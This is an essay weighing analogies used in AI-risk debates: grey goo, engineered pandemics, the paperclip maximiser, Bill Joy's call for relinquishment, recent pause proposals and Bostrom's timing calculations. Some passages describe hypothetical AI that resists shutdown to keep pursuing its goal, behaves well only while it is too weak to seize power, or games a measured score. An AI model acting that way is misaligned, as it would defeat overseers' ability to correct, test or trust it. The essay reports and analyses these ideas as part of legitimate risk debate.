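# Comparing AI with grey goo, engineered pandemics and the paperclip maximiser: do the analogies support caution?

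## The dangers AI is compared with, and how an argument from analogy works

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to computer systems that do work otherwise requiring human thought and to the field that builds them. People who want to slow or stop AI development often compare it with other technological dangers, and people who want it to continue often attack these comparisons. Three common comparisons are with "grey goo", engineered pandemics and the paperclip maximiser. The computer scientist Bill Joy had already grouped self-copying machines and engineered organisms with intelligent robots in an essay in 2000.

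Grey goo is a scenario from nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. In the scenario, someone builds a microscopic machine that gathers raw material from its surroundings and assembles a copy of itself. The copies also copy themselves, so their number keeps doubling. If they can use living matter as raw material and nothing stops them, they consume plants, animals and people across the Earth. Nobody has built such a machine.

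A pandemic is a worldwide outbreak of disease. Natural pandemics, such as the influenza of 1918, have killed tens of millions of people. An engineered pandemic starts with a virus or bacterium that people have made or altered, perhaps to make it spread more easily or kill more of those who catch it. It might escape in a laboratory accident, or someone might release it on purpose.

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised. In it, a very capable AI has a single goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI is not hostile to people, but it takes control of factories, metal and energy because they help it make paperclips, and it resists anyone who tries to switch it off because it could not make paperclips while off.

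### The form of the argument

Philosophers call the familiar case in an analogy the source and the case one wants to learn about the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the bare form of the argument:

1. The source resembles the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. So the target has that feature too, or one like it.

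An argument from analogy never establishes its conclusion with certainty. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too have living creatures.

The three comparisons differ at the second step. Natural pandemics meet it on the historical record, while engineered ones involve some conjecture. With grey goo, the further feature (the destruction of the living world) is a prediction about an unbuilt technology, so every doubt about the nanomachines also applies to the conclusion about AI. The paperclip maximiser is already an AI, so it provides no separate source for an analogy and works instead as an illustration. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, lists teaching, mental models, scientific creativity and persuasion among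 the uses of analogy. The paperclip story belongs with teaching because it makes a line of reasoning about goals easy to picture, and its value depends on how good that reasoning is.

Counting resemblances is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because there is no agreed way to count properties and the person making the argument picks which ones to list. John Stuart Mill came close to this method in the nineteenth century when he suggested that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, we should expect them to agree in any further one with a probability of 0.9. Some resemblances are also irrelevant to the conclusion. For example, "has the same colour as", among swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

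The argument still needs a reason why the shared features should lead to the same outcome. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, included this requirement in her 1966 account of analogy. She held that the source and target must share observable properties, that those properties must be causally connected to the further feature in the source, and that nobody must have shown that the target lacks anything essential to that causal connection. Physicists once reasoned about heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. On Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

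Paul Bartha's 2010 version is looser and easier to apply. It requires a clear connection, which Bartha calls prior association, between the shared features and the outcome in the source. The connection may be a cause, a mathematical proof or some other dependence. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and there is none if the target lacks something the connection needs. Allowing connections other than causes matters because people have sometimes made good analogies before they understood the causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and guessed that it would share a thirteenth, attraction to metal points. Franklin had no causal account linking the twelve to the thirteenth, and added: "Let the experiment be made." The philosopher John Norton doubts that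 any general rule will ever separate good analogies from bad, and thinks the strength of each depends on particular facts about the cases. Even so, Bartha's two requirements are a good guide to which facts to look for.

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital put new software into service but left old code active on one server. When the market opened, that code began sending unintended orders, and the firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes while its staff looked for the fault. Someone might apply this case to AI, the target, and argue that companies risk heavy losses before a person can step in if they let AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) run their computer networks. Both systems act without approval for each step and faster than a person can diagnose a fault. In the source, these features clearly contributed to the loss, because orders piled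 up while staff diagnosed the fault.

A programmer wrote the rules that Knight's code followed, whereas an AI agent gets most of its behaviour from training. That difference is large, but it doesn't weaken this argument, because the explanation of the loss doesn't depend on where the code's behaviour came from. Knight's code could also commit the firm's money directly, which is how it did the damage. The argument therefore fails for an agent that can only propose changes for a person to approve. The Knight Capital case also gives no support to the conclusion that AI agents will resist a shutdown, since Knight's code didn't resist one. Whether a difference matters depends on the conclusion one is trying to draw, so the question "is AI like X?" has no answer on its own.

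### Possibility, likelihood and policy

People use analogies to show that something could happen, to indicate how likely it is, and to recommend what to do about it. Each use needs different support, but people often move from one to another without noticing.

An analogy needs the least evidence when it is used to show that something is possible. A single case is enough, provided that the same connection could hold in the target. The Knight Capital case, for example, is enough to refute the claim that staff watching an automated system can always stop it in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a slightly higher standard, on which an analogy shows that an idea deserves investigation without assigning it a probability. Many scientific analogies are meant to meet only this standard.

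Judging how likely an outcome is requires knowing how often the connection produces it, including the cases where nothing went wrong. Automated trading systems, for example, run every working day, almost always without ruining their owners. One would also need to know that the target resembles the source in whatever affects how often the outcome occurs. Later verdicts on Reid's argument about the planets illustrate the gap between suggesting something and showing that it is likely. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found the argument "suggestive" because it concluded so little, while Mill dismissed it because people knew so little about the other planets. These verdicts are compatible if Stebbing was asking whether the idea was worth investigating and Mill was asking whether to believe it.

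There is also a formal reason why analogy by itself moves probabilities so little. On the Bayesian account of evidence, a fact E supports a hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, when

Pr(H | E and K) > Pr(H | K).

The facts in an analogy are usually ones that everyone in the argument already knew. If the evidence E is already part of the background knowledge K, adding it to K does not make the hypothesis more probable. Someone who hears of Knight Capital for the first time does learn something, but can learn it only once. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought analogy was useful at an earlier stage, for showing that a hypothesis is serious enough to deserve a starting probability, which later observation can raise or lower. Applied to AI, this would mean that a comparison with a virus can show that a risk deserves consideration, but further judgements of its probability have to rest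 on evidence about AI systems.

An analogy needs still more support to justify a policy. *Analogy bank for AI safety*, a collection of comparisons for use in debate, includes the argument that AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, so governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes. This is hard to fault, mainly because "regulate" doesn't specify a measure. A particular measure, such as a heavy tax on every sale, raises questions that the harmfulness of cigarettes doesn't answer. How likely is AI to cause harm? Would the tax reduce that harm, when the person who suffers from an AI system may not be the person who bought it? What would people lose? Few would miss cigarettes, but a tax that slowed AI might also slow medical research.

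Some advocates of caution would skip the middle step and say that when the possible harm is human extinction, the possibility alone is reason enough to act. They may be right, but their recommendation then depends on a separate argument about stakes, and that argument has to account for the possibility that forgoing a technology could also have terrible consequences.

### What reviews of AI analogies have found

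Participants interviewed for *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) still reasoned about AI governance through analogies with other technologies, institutions and areas of policy. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes such borrowing as a normal way for institutions to learn, but says AI does not fit easily into the models that policymakers borrow. Rules that protect individual rights, for instance, address harm to particular people and can fail to cover a change in how decisions are made across a whole society.

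In 2023 the researcher Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. Some concern what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick) and some how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher). Others concern how people relate to it (as a tool, an animal or a slave), what it is for (a weapon, a substitute for labour, the new electricity), or its side effects (from pollution to existential risk). The survey is now dated. By late 2025, according to the blog Making Science Public (2025), there were dozens of newer papers on AI metaphors, and the metaphors themselves had shifted.

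Maas's examples of how analogies influence people have lasted better than the list. Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops strongly influenced the early public debate about nanotechnology, the field that the idea of grey goo came from. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards policing and punishment, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. The effect was limited, since most people in both groups still gave law-and-order answers, though the majority was smaller in the "virus" group.

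One analogy in the Institute for Law & AI survey fails Bartha's test. Computer-security specialists have traditionally published the software flaws they find because this helps defenders repair them, and some AI researchers have argued by analogy for publishing AI work that others could misuse. But the benefit of publishing software flaws depends on their being easy to repair. Where an AI system exploits people's trust, for example by producing convincing false messages, a repair may be very difficult or impossible. The survey also warns that a favoured analogy obscures alternatives, and that an analogy written into statute is hard to remove.

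Researchers have examined the comparison with nuclear weapons more thoroughly than any other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the technology's early years, strategy between rival states, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy point to many differences: AI is software, private companies build most of it, it has countless civilian uses, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has created agreement about the danger.

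Hatz grants the differences but replies that much of this literature does not depend on close similarity. Nuclear strategy supplies a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence and stability, and its failures serve as warnings. Bold proposals for AI are also easier to discuss because statesmen once seriously discussed international control of atomic energy. Sometimes the differences are instructive. Many writers have proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Others objected that inspectors can track uranium but not code, which led some researchers to ask what part of AI is physical. Their answer was advanced computer chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. The parallel is still imperfect, because a finished model is a file of numbers that anyone who obtains it can copy, while uranium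 cannot be copied.

This is a fair but limited defence of the analogy. A vocabulary, a warning and a wider range of options all help people to see what might happen or what might fail. None of them indicates how probable a catastrophe from AI is, and several of the reviewed works concede that nuclear history is a single case that nobody can rerun with one thing changed. The sample also somewhat favours the analogy. Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case and left out those that discuss the comparison without engaging closely with nuclear history or theory, so people who had found the analogy useful were bound to be in the majority.

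The advice drawn from an analogy can depend on what AI is compared with. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and fifty years of computing. The nuclear comparison leads to containment, independent evaluation and liability, while the industrial one leads to retraining, infrastructure and competition policy. Makrehchi uses the history of computing mainly to predict a few large producers, many users and less privacy. Makrehchi holds that all three comparisons fit at once, which is reasonable but leaves open how to choose when containment and growth conflict.

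### Many precedents at once

According to textbooks on reasoning, several analogies for the same conclusion make a better case than one. A catalogue published in January 2026 applies this idea to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. It lists thirteen ways such a system could cause catastrophe and gives several precedents from history and biology for each.

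An argument from analogy can work well when its cases share a mechanism. Chinese dairy suppliers added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, to watered-down milk because inspectors measured nitrogen as a stand-in for protein. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks assembled risky mortgages into bundles that suited the rating agencies' models and received top ratings for them. Schools under pressure to raise test scores drill their pupils in the test. In each case, people had to satisfy a measure and found an easier way than doing what it was meant to check. Because the settings differ so much, this repetition is good evidence that the mechanism isn't specific to any one of them. It also applies fairly easily to AI, because developers train AI systems to increase a measurable score.

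The catalogue is weaker where it compares AI with hired soldiers who turned on their employers. It cites the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' household troops, who murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne; the Janissaries in Istanbul, who killed a reforming sultan; and the Wagner Group, which sent columns towards Moscow in 2023. It omits the Swiss Guard, many of whom died defending Pope Clement VII when a mutinous army took Rome in 1527. Twenty betrayals would be a rate of 80 per cent among 25 hired forces but 1 per cent among 2,000. The rate cannot be worked out from a list of betrayals alone, and adding more betrayals would not help. The soldiers also wanted pay and power before anyone hired them, and the dispute is about whether an AI would want anything comparable.

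So the precedents show that these failures recur in human affairs, which is the catalogue's stated aim, but they do not establish the stronger claim at the start of its sections, that superintelligence poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

Hopeful analogies can have the same fault. Makrehchi reviews writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the exchange of peoples, crops and diseases after 1492, industrialisation, nuclear weapons and the internet, and finds that institutions absorbed every shock. None was a true "singularity", a break after which the old means of government stopped working for good. The conquest of the Americas appears on both lists. Makrehchi treats the years after 1492 as an enormous upheaval that states and markets absorbed, while the catalogue uses the victories of Cortés and Pizarro to show what happens to the weaker side. Both descriptions are accurate, but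 the institutions that absorbed the upheaval did not include the Aztec and Inca states, which the conquest destroyed.

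## The case for restraint: technologies that copy themselves

Bill Joy's argument is more specific than a list of precedents because he named the property he thought made certain new technologies dangerous, their ability to copy themselves. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist when *Wired* magazine published his essay in April 2000. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions about robots had alarmed him, as had a passage Kurzweil quoted from the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) asked people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and to stop seeking some of the knowledge behind them, which he called relinquishment.

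### Joy's argument in steps

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics share a property that bombs lack. Their products can make more of themselves, so a single accident or attack can grow.
2. Using these technologies takes knowledge. It does not take rare materials or large facilities.
3. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to cause destruction that once required a state.
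4. Companies are developing the technologies for profit and in competition, so development will not slow down by itself.
5. Defences will come too late or will be about as dangerous as the things they defend against.
6. Relinquishment is therefore the only realistic option.

Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that messages in a network can multiply out of control, but he thought the worst result was a disabled machine or network. Copying in the physical world worried him far more. With genetic engineering, he feared a plague like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, which a molecular biologist makes and releases after his family is murdered. With nanotechnology, he feared grey goo, which he thought a simple laboratory accident could start. He also expected robots that make evolved copies of themselves soon after someone built an intelligent robot.

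Much of the argument depends on a contrast with nuclear weapons. A country that wanted a bomb in the twentieth century needed uranium or plutonium, which are hard to obtain and refine, and information that governments kept secret. Governments did the work in their own laboratories. Military uses were reasonably easy to separate from commercial ones, and outsiders could detect a test by its radioactivity. Joy thought that the new technologies lacked these controls. They depended on knowledge, which is easy to copy, rather than on rare materials. Companies were also developing them for the market, with no clear line between a product and a weapon. He called the resulting danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", by contrast with weapons of mass destruction.

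Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment. Emigrating into space would leave most people behind, and the emigrants might take the dangers with them. Defensive shields might malfunction like an immune system that attacks its own body.

Relinquishment would need inspections, which Joy imagined as similar to those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as physical sites. He saw that inspection becomes harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a permitted one. Companies would have to reveal trade secrets, presumably in return for new protection of their intellectual property, and people would resist the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on violations, "even at high personal cost".

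Joy did not specify which lines of research should stop. He wrote that humanity would understand what to relinquish if it could agree on what it wanted, which leaves the hardest part of the proposal undone.

### Which steps rest on analogy

A reader in 2000 could check some of these steps. Organisms do reproduce, and information is easier to copy than plutonium. Commercial genetic engineering was well advanced, since more than half of the world's soybeans already contained genes from other species. Joy also claimed that knowledge alone would be enough to cause mass destruction, but he didn't describe anyone who could cause it that way.

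The most alarming steps in Joy's argument rest on analogy. Nobody had a self-copying nanomachine to study, so Joy relied on the engineer Eric Drexler, who had compared such machines to tough bacteria that spread like pollen. For robots, he relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared them to the North American placental mammals that displaced almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years after a land bridge joined the continents. Those animals were competing for resources, so the comparison applies only if robots competed with people for resources and nothing restrained them. Moravec saw this, and thought that governments could perhaps keep people comfortable for a long while by taxing the robots' output.

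Joy also used the atomic bomb to show how hard it is to stop a project once it is under way. American physicists worked on the bomb because they feared Hitler would get one, yet they carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Joy thought the most likely reason was momentum, because the first test was close. But the war against Japan was still going on, which could also explain why they continued.

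### How the forecasts have fared

Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, was "quite likely within the next 20 years". Nobody had made that breakthrough by 2020, and nobody has since. His confidence came largely from a single conversation. Physicists had earlier convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, but in the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made from individual molecules were now practical. Joy expected these circuits to replace lithography, which makes computer chips by using light to draw patterns on silicon, and to become "enormously lucrative" within the decade. They didn't, and manufacturers still use lithography.

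Joy's forecast for robots is not due yet. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, when he expected computers to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He was roughly right about computing power, though the increase did not come in the way he expected. A common AI chip of 2025 performs about a million billion simple operations a second, while a good desktop computer of 2000 managed a few billion at most.

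Machine intelligence has also advanced a great deal, but mostly as software running in large datacentres. No robot can build another from raw materials. Software is easy to copy, but Joy regarded runaway copying inside computers as a nuisance. His forecast about thinking machines has therefore held up much better than his forecasts about machines that reproduce, and people who want to stop AI today rely mainly on the first.

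### The calls to stop or pause AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, argue that superintelligence will lead to human extinction if it is built with methods and understanding like today's.

Yudkowsky and Soares see testing as the central difficulty. Developers have to align an AI (get it to pursue what they intend) while it is still too weak to kill them, and the alignment then has to last once it is strong enough. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, describes someone who considers making a colleague, Bob, dictator of the country and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up, so the trial reveals little about what he would do with an army. Developers could instead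 trick a weak AI into believing it had a chance to seize power, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI weak enough to fall for the trick is a different system from the one that matters.

Adler points out in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares believe humanity could solve the problem by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight did, if people were free to fail and try again. They even want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. In a supplementary answer, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky rejects "now or never" as a false choice.

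The argument is weakest on the question of how much the decisive case would differ from the tests. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says the book's core argument rests on this difference and finds that argument much weaker than they claim. Developers will have many chances to notice and correct a fault if AI systems improve in small steps and each generation behaves much like the last, but they may have none if a system rapidly improves itself. Success with today's models can't show which of these will happen.

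The non-profit Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton all signed, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures. An accompanying note lists worries ranging from people becoming economically obsolete to human extinction, so signing doesn't imply accepting Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

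By August 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies were asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In posts on X, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Associated Press, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit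 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

This is close to the whistleblowing that Joy had asked for. Coxon's testimony is good evidence of what people inside the companies fear, especially since he had heard executives express fears in private that they softened in public, but it is weaker evidence that the fears are correct. He wanted American companies to agree on a pace of development, and thought that preventing a global race might require a ban on improving models, though only a temporary one. Within days the heads of several leading AI companies had endorsed some kind of slowdown.

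On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill included penalties of up to 20 years in prison and was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump opposed such controls and described AI as a race the United States was winning.

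The bill's definition is broader than its name suggests. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts as superintelligence any AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The 2025 statement, by contrast, concerns AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A court could plausibly decide that some existing models meet the bill's definition. The sponsors might then have unintentionally banned a technology already in wide use, although Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

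### What the present case keeps from Joy

Today's advocates of restraint agree with Joy that competition drives development. Coxon describes a company whose staff understand the danger but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. Yudkowsky and Soares share Joy's distrust of technical defences. Some people propose building several superintelligences to police one another, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this scheme, too, would have to work the first time.

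They also keep his most controversial idea, the limit on knowledge, and make it far more specific. Article VIII of their draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and kinds of AI other than machine learning. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. A ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing the research, so it would apply to university lecturers as well as companies with datacentres.

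The argument now rarely involves the small groups Joy worried about. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the largest AI datacentres hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, use as much power as a small city, and can be found by satellite. Hiding one inside a mountain would not help much, because running 200,000 chips on diesel generators would take about 20 tanker trucks of fuel a day. The chips come from a few manufacturers, which depend on 200-ton machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In this respect, building advanced AI is closer to Joy's description of nuclear weapons than to his description of the new technologies, which makes restraint easier to enforce than he feared.

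Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect this advantage to last. Researchers keep finding ways to train a given AI with fewer chips, and running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. If training requirements keep falling, a small group could eventually do what now takes a large company, and Joy's premise would apply again. This is why the draft treaty covers research into training AI on consumer hardware.

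Other advocates of caution never gave up Joy's premise. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI escapes control. An AI that does exactly what its user asks may therefore still be dangerous. The Sanders–Casar bill also covers this danger by banning systems with certain "precursor" traits, which would include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

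Yudkowsky and Soares warn about systems that outthink their makers rather than small groups with self-copying tools. Joy also raised this idea, drawing on Moravec, but he wrote that destructive self-replication should "most of all" make people pause. Viruses and weeds provide countless examples of things that multiply out of control, but nothing has ever outthought the whole of humanity, so the new case has to rest mainly on reasoning about how AI systems learn and what they would do with more power. Bob and the mock dictatorship make that reasoning easier to follow, but they don't add evidence for it.

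### When an error cannot be undone

The case for restraint is strongest when it rests on irreversibility. Engineers usually make things safe by learning from failures. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the next aircraft is safer. This method works only if people survive the failure and can still change course. They could not do so if the failure killed everyone or left people permanently under the control of machines, and conclusive proof of the danger might come only with the disaster itself. By contrast, people can usually correct excessive caution later. Advocates of restraint therefore conclude that caution is due before the danger is proven.

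In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a story in which aliens offer humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery, but will destroy the Earth if it fails. Scientists have just discovered Newton's mechanics, which has passed almost every test they can devise. The only warnings are small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who refused permission because of these anomalies would seem unreasonable but would be right, because Newton's mechanics fails near the speed of light. The story shows that many successful tests can mislead when conditions change, but it can't establish that AI is such a case, since many theories do carry over to new conditions.

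A simple calculation helps to show what the argument needs. Suppose that building superintelligence now has a probability p of permanent catastrophe, and that building it after a delay has a probability q. Let V be the value of a good outcome compared with catastrophe, and D the cost of waiting, which includes medical treatments that arrive late. Waiting is better when

(p − q)V > D.

If a delay would reduce the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, it is worth anything up to 5 per cent of V. That is an enormous amount if V includes the lives of everyone now alive and all their descendants. But a high p is not enough, because the inequality depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. If researchers can learn little about safety without more advanced models to study, p and q may be almost equal. If a less careful country builds superintelligence during the delay, the risk may even rise. Advocates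 of a pause therefore have to explain how people would use the time and how to stop others from going ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal, addresses the second problem. It would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people have developed adequate safeguards.

Nobody has a reliable figure for p. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hinton called a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. These informed judgements show that some well-placed people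 take the danger seriously, but nobody can check them against a record of past cases.

Critics commonly object that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, because one can imagine a way for nearly any invention to end the world. A new vaccine might help a worse virus evolve, or a particle collider might create something that swallows the Earth. Giving up a technology could also be fatal if people later needed it to survive a disaster.

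Defenders reply that the rule applies only to harm that is both irreversible and worldwide, which excludes most technologies. Car crashes cause irreversible harm but don't threaten everyone at once, and a financial crisis can spread around the world but eventually ends. The rule also excludes some dangers that advocates of restraint mention. Sanders has warned of an AI catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl, but humanity survived Chernobyl and could learn from it. The risk of a disaster that size is a good reason for strict regulation, but it doesn't justify the special rule.

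The reply deals with most of the objection, but some far-fetched dangers would be both irreversible and worldwide. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy reports that a revised calculation reduced the chance of destroying the world to three in a million, and that Teller later dismissed it entirely. The rule should therefore apply only when there is also a plausible way for the harm to happen that nobody has been able to rule out. The physicists knew which reaction to worry about and could calculate whether it would spread. Nobody can yet do the same for a superintelligent AI, which is a good reason to treat it differently from a particle collider. It is also why estimates of the danger vary so much.

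With these conditions, the argument supports a prohibition that ends once the risk has fallen far enough, which is roughly what the 2025 signatories asked for. It supports a permanent ban, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, much less strongly. A ban that lasted forever would also be irreversible, and people would lose whatever good a safe superintelligence could have done.

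## The case against Luddite responses

The first replies to Joy's essay appeared within weeks, and several critics took the dangers as seriously as he did. Kurzweil often ended up defending Joy against people who thought self-copying machines impossible, but in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) rejected Joy's remedy, relinquishment. The philosopher Max More belonged to the Extropy Institute, a group that hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". Two nanotechnology researchers, Freitas and Merkle (2004), later argued in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that attempts to block research would make the world more dangerous.

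These critics, and the people who now want AI to advance quickly, rely on five arguments. Giving up a technology means losing its benefits. Nobody could enforce the decision. The least scrupulous people would carry on and gain an advantage. Responsible people would stop building defences. A ban strict enough to work would need oppressive surveillance. These arguments don't all apply fully to the same ban, because few benefits are lost if nobody obeys it, and nobody gains an advantage by cheating if everybody obeys it. They work better as a dilemma, in which a weak ban lets the least scrupulous people go ahead and a strict one takes away the benefits and a good deal of freedom.

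### Lost benefits

Kurzweil imagines telling people two centuries ago that their descendants would keep enough nuclear weapons to destroy all mammalian life. They would think the risk mad. Yet hardly anyone in 2000 would have chosen to go back to the short, poor and disease-ridden lives that nearly everybody led in that earlier time. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments. Kurzweil asks whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that work on new treatments must stop because someone might misuse it.

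Writing for the Extropy Institute, More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which Pascal recommended believing in God because it risks little for the chance of an infinite reward. Relinquishment would be an equally easy choice if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the chance of extinction, but More denied both. He thought a worldwide ban had practically no chance of succeeding, and he counted among its harms the deaths of everyone whose disease the forbidden technologies might have cured.

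Nick Bostrom, who spent years warning about the dangers of superintelligence, has since turned the argument about lost benefits into a calculation. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without it. With it they might have about 1,400, which is the average lifetime if the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds never rose with age. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, a launch lengthens the average remaining life whenever

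(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

This result looks absurd partly because it compares launching now with never launching, but most advocates of restraint, including Yudkowsky and Soares, want superintelligence eventually. It does count against a permanent ban if one cares only about people now alive and values a 1,400-year life at 35 times a 40-year one. Few people would stake their lives on those terms. Bostrom's later models allow for this reluctance and favour somewhat longer waits.

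### How much a delay has to achieve

Invented inputs show how large a fall in risk would repay the cost of waiting. Suppose that a year's delay costs one million lives because cures arrive late, and that eight billion people would die if AI caused human extinction. The delay breaks even when the lives it can be expected to save equal the lives it costs:

8,000,000,000 × (reduction in the chance of extinction) = 1,000,000.

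The reduction is 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. On these inputs, a year that lowered the risk from 5 per cent to 4.98 per cent would be worthwhile.

The true number of deaths caused by delay could be far higher. Bostrom's figure is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent all of them from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.78 percentage points to break even. That is close to the upper limit, since medicines need trials and factories, and some people would still die in accidents. Even so, a one-year delay that reduced the risk by one percentage point would more than break even.

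Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, is one of the clearest current advocates of speed. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both answers fit the calculation above. Cutting the risk by ten points would save an expected 800 million lives, while a one-year delay would lose at most 62 million. Cutting it by one point would save 80 million, while a ten-year delay could lose more than 600 million. Barnett puts that last figure at nearly a billion, which seems too high even if AI prevented every death. Someone who wants a pause could accept this arithmetic but reject Barnett's view that the risk is very low and that delay would barely change it.

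Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. In his simplest model of timing, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)],

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m is the yearly death rate before a launch and n is the rate after a successful one. Suppose p is 20 per cent and research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. With Bostrom's death rates, people should wait about three years and then launch, at a risk of about 10 per cent.

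That answer depends heavily on m. Bostrom sets it at 1 in 40, which gives the right average lifetime, but 62 million deaths a year among eight billion people is about 1 in 130. The figures differ because most people die old, while the model spreads deaths evenly over time. The lower figure is more realistic for a delay of a few years, and with it the same formula gives a wait of about eight years and a launch at about 3 per cent. Bostrom's more elaborate models would give other numbers, but correcting this one input more than doubles the wait, so these models should not serve as a timetable.

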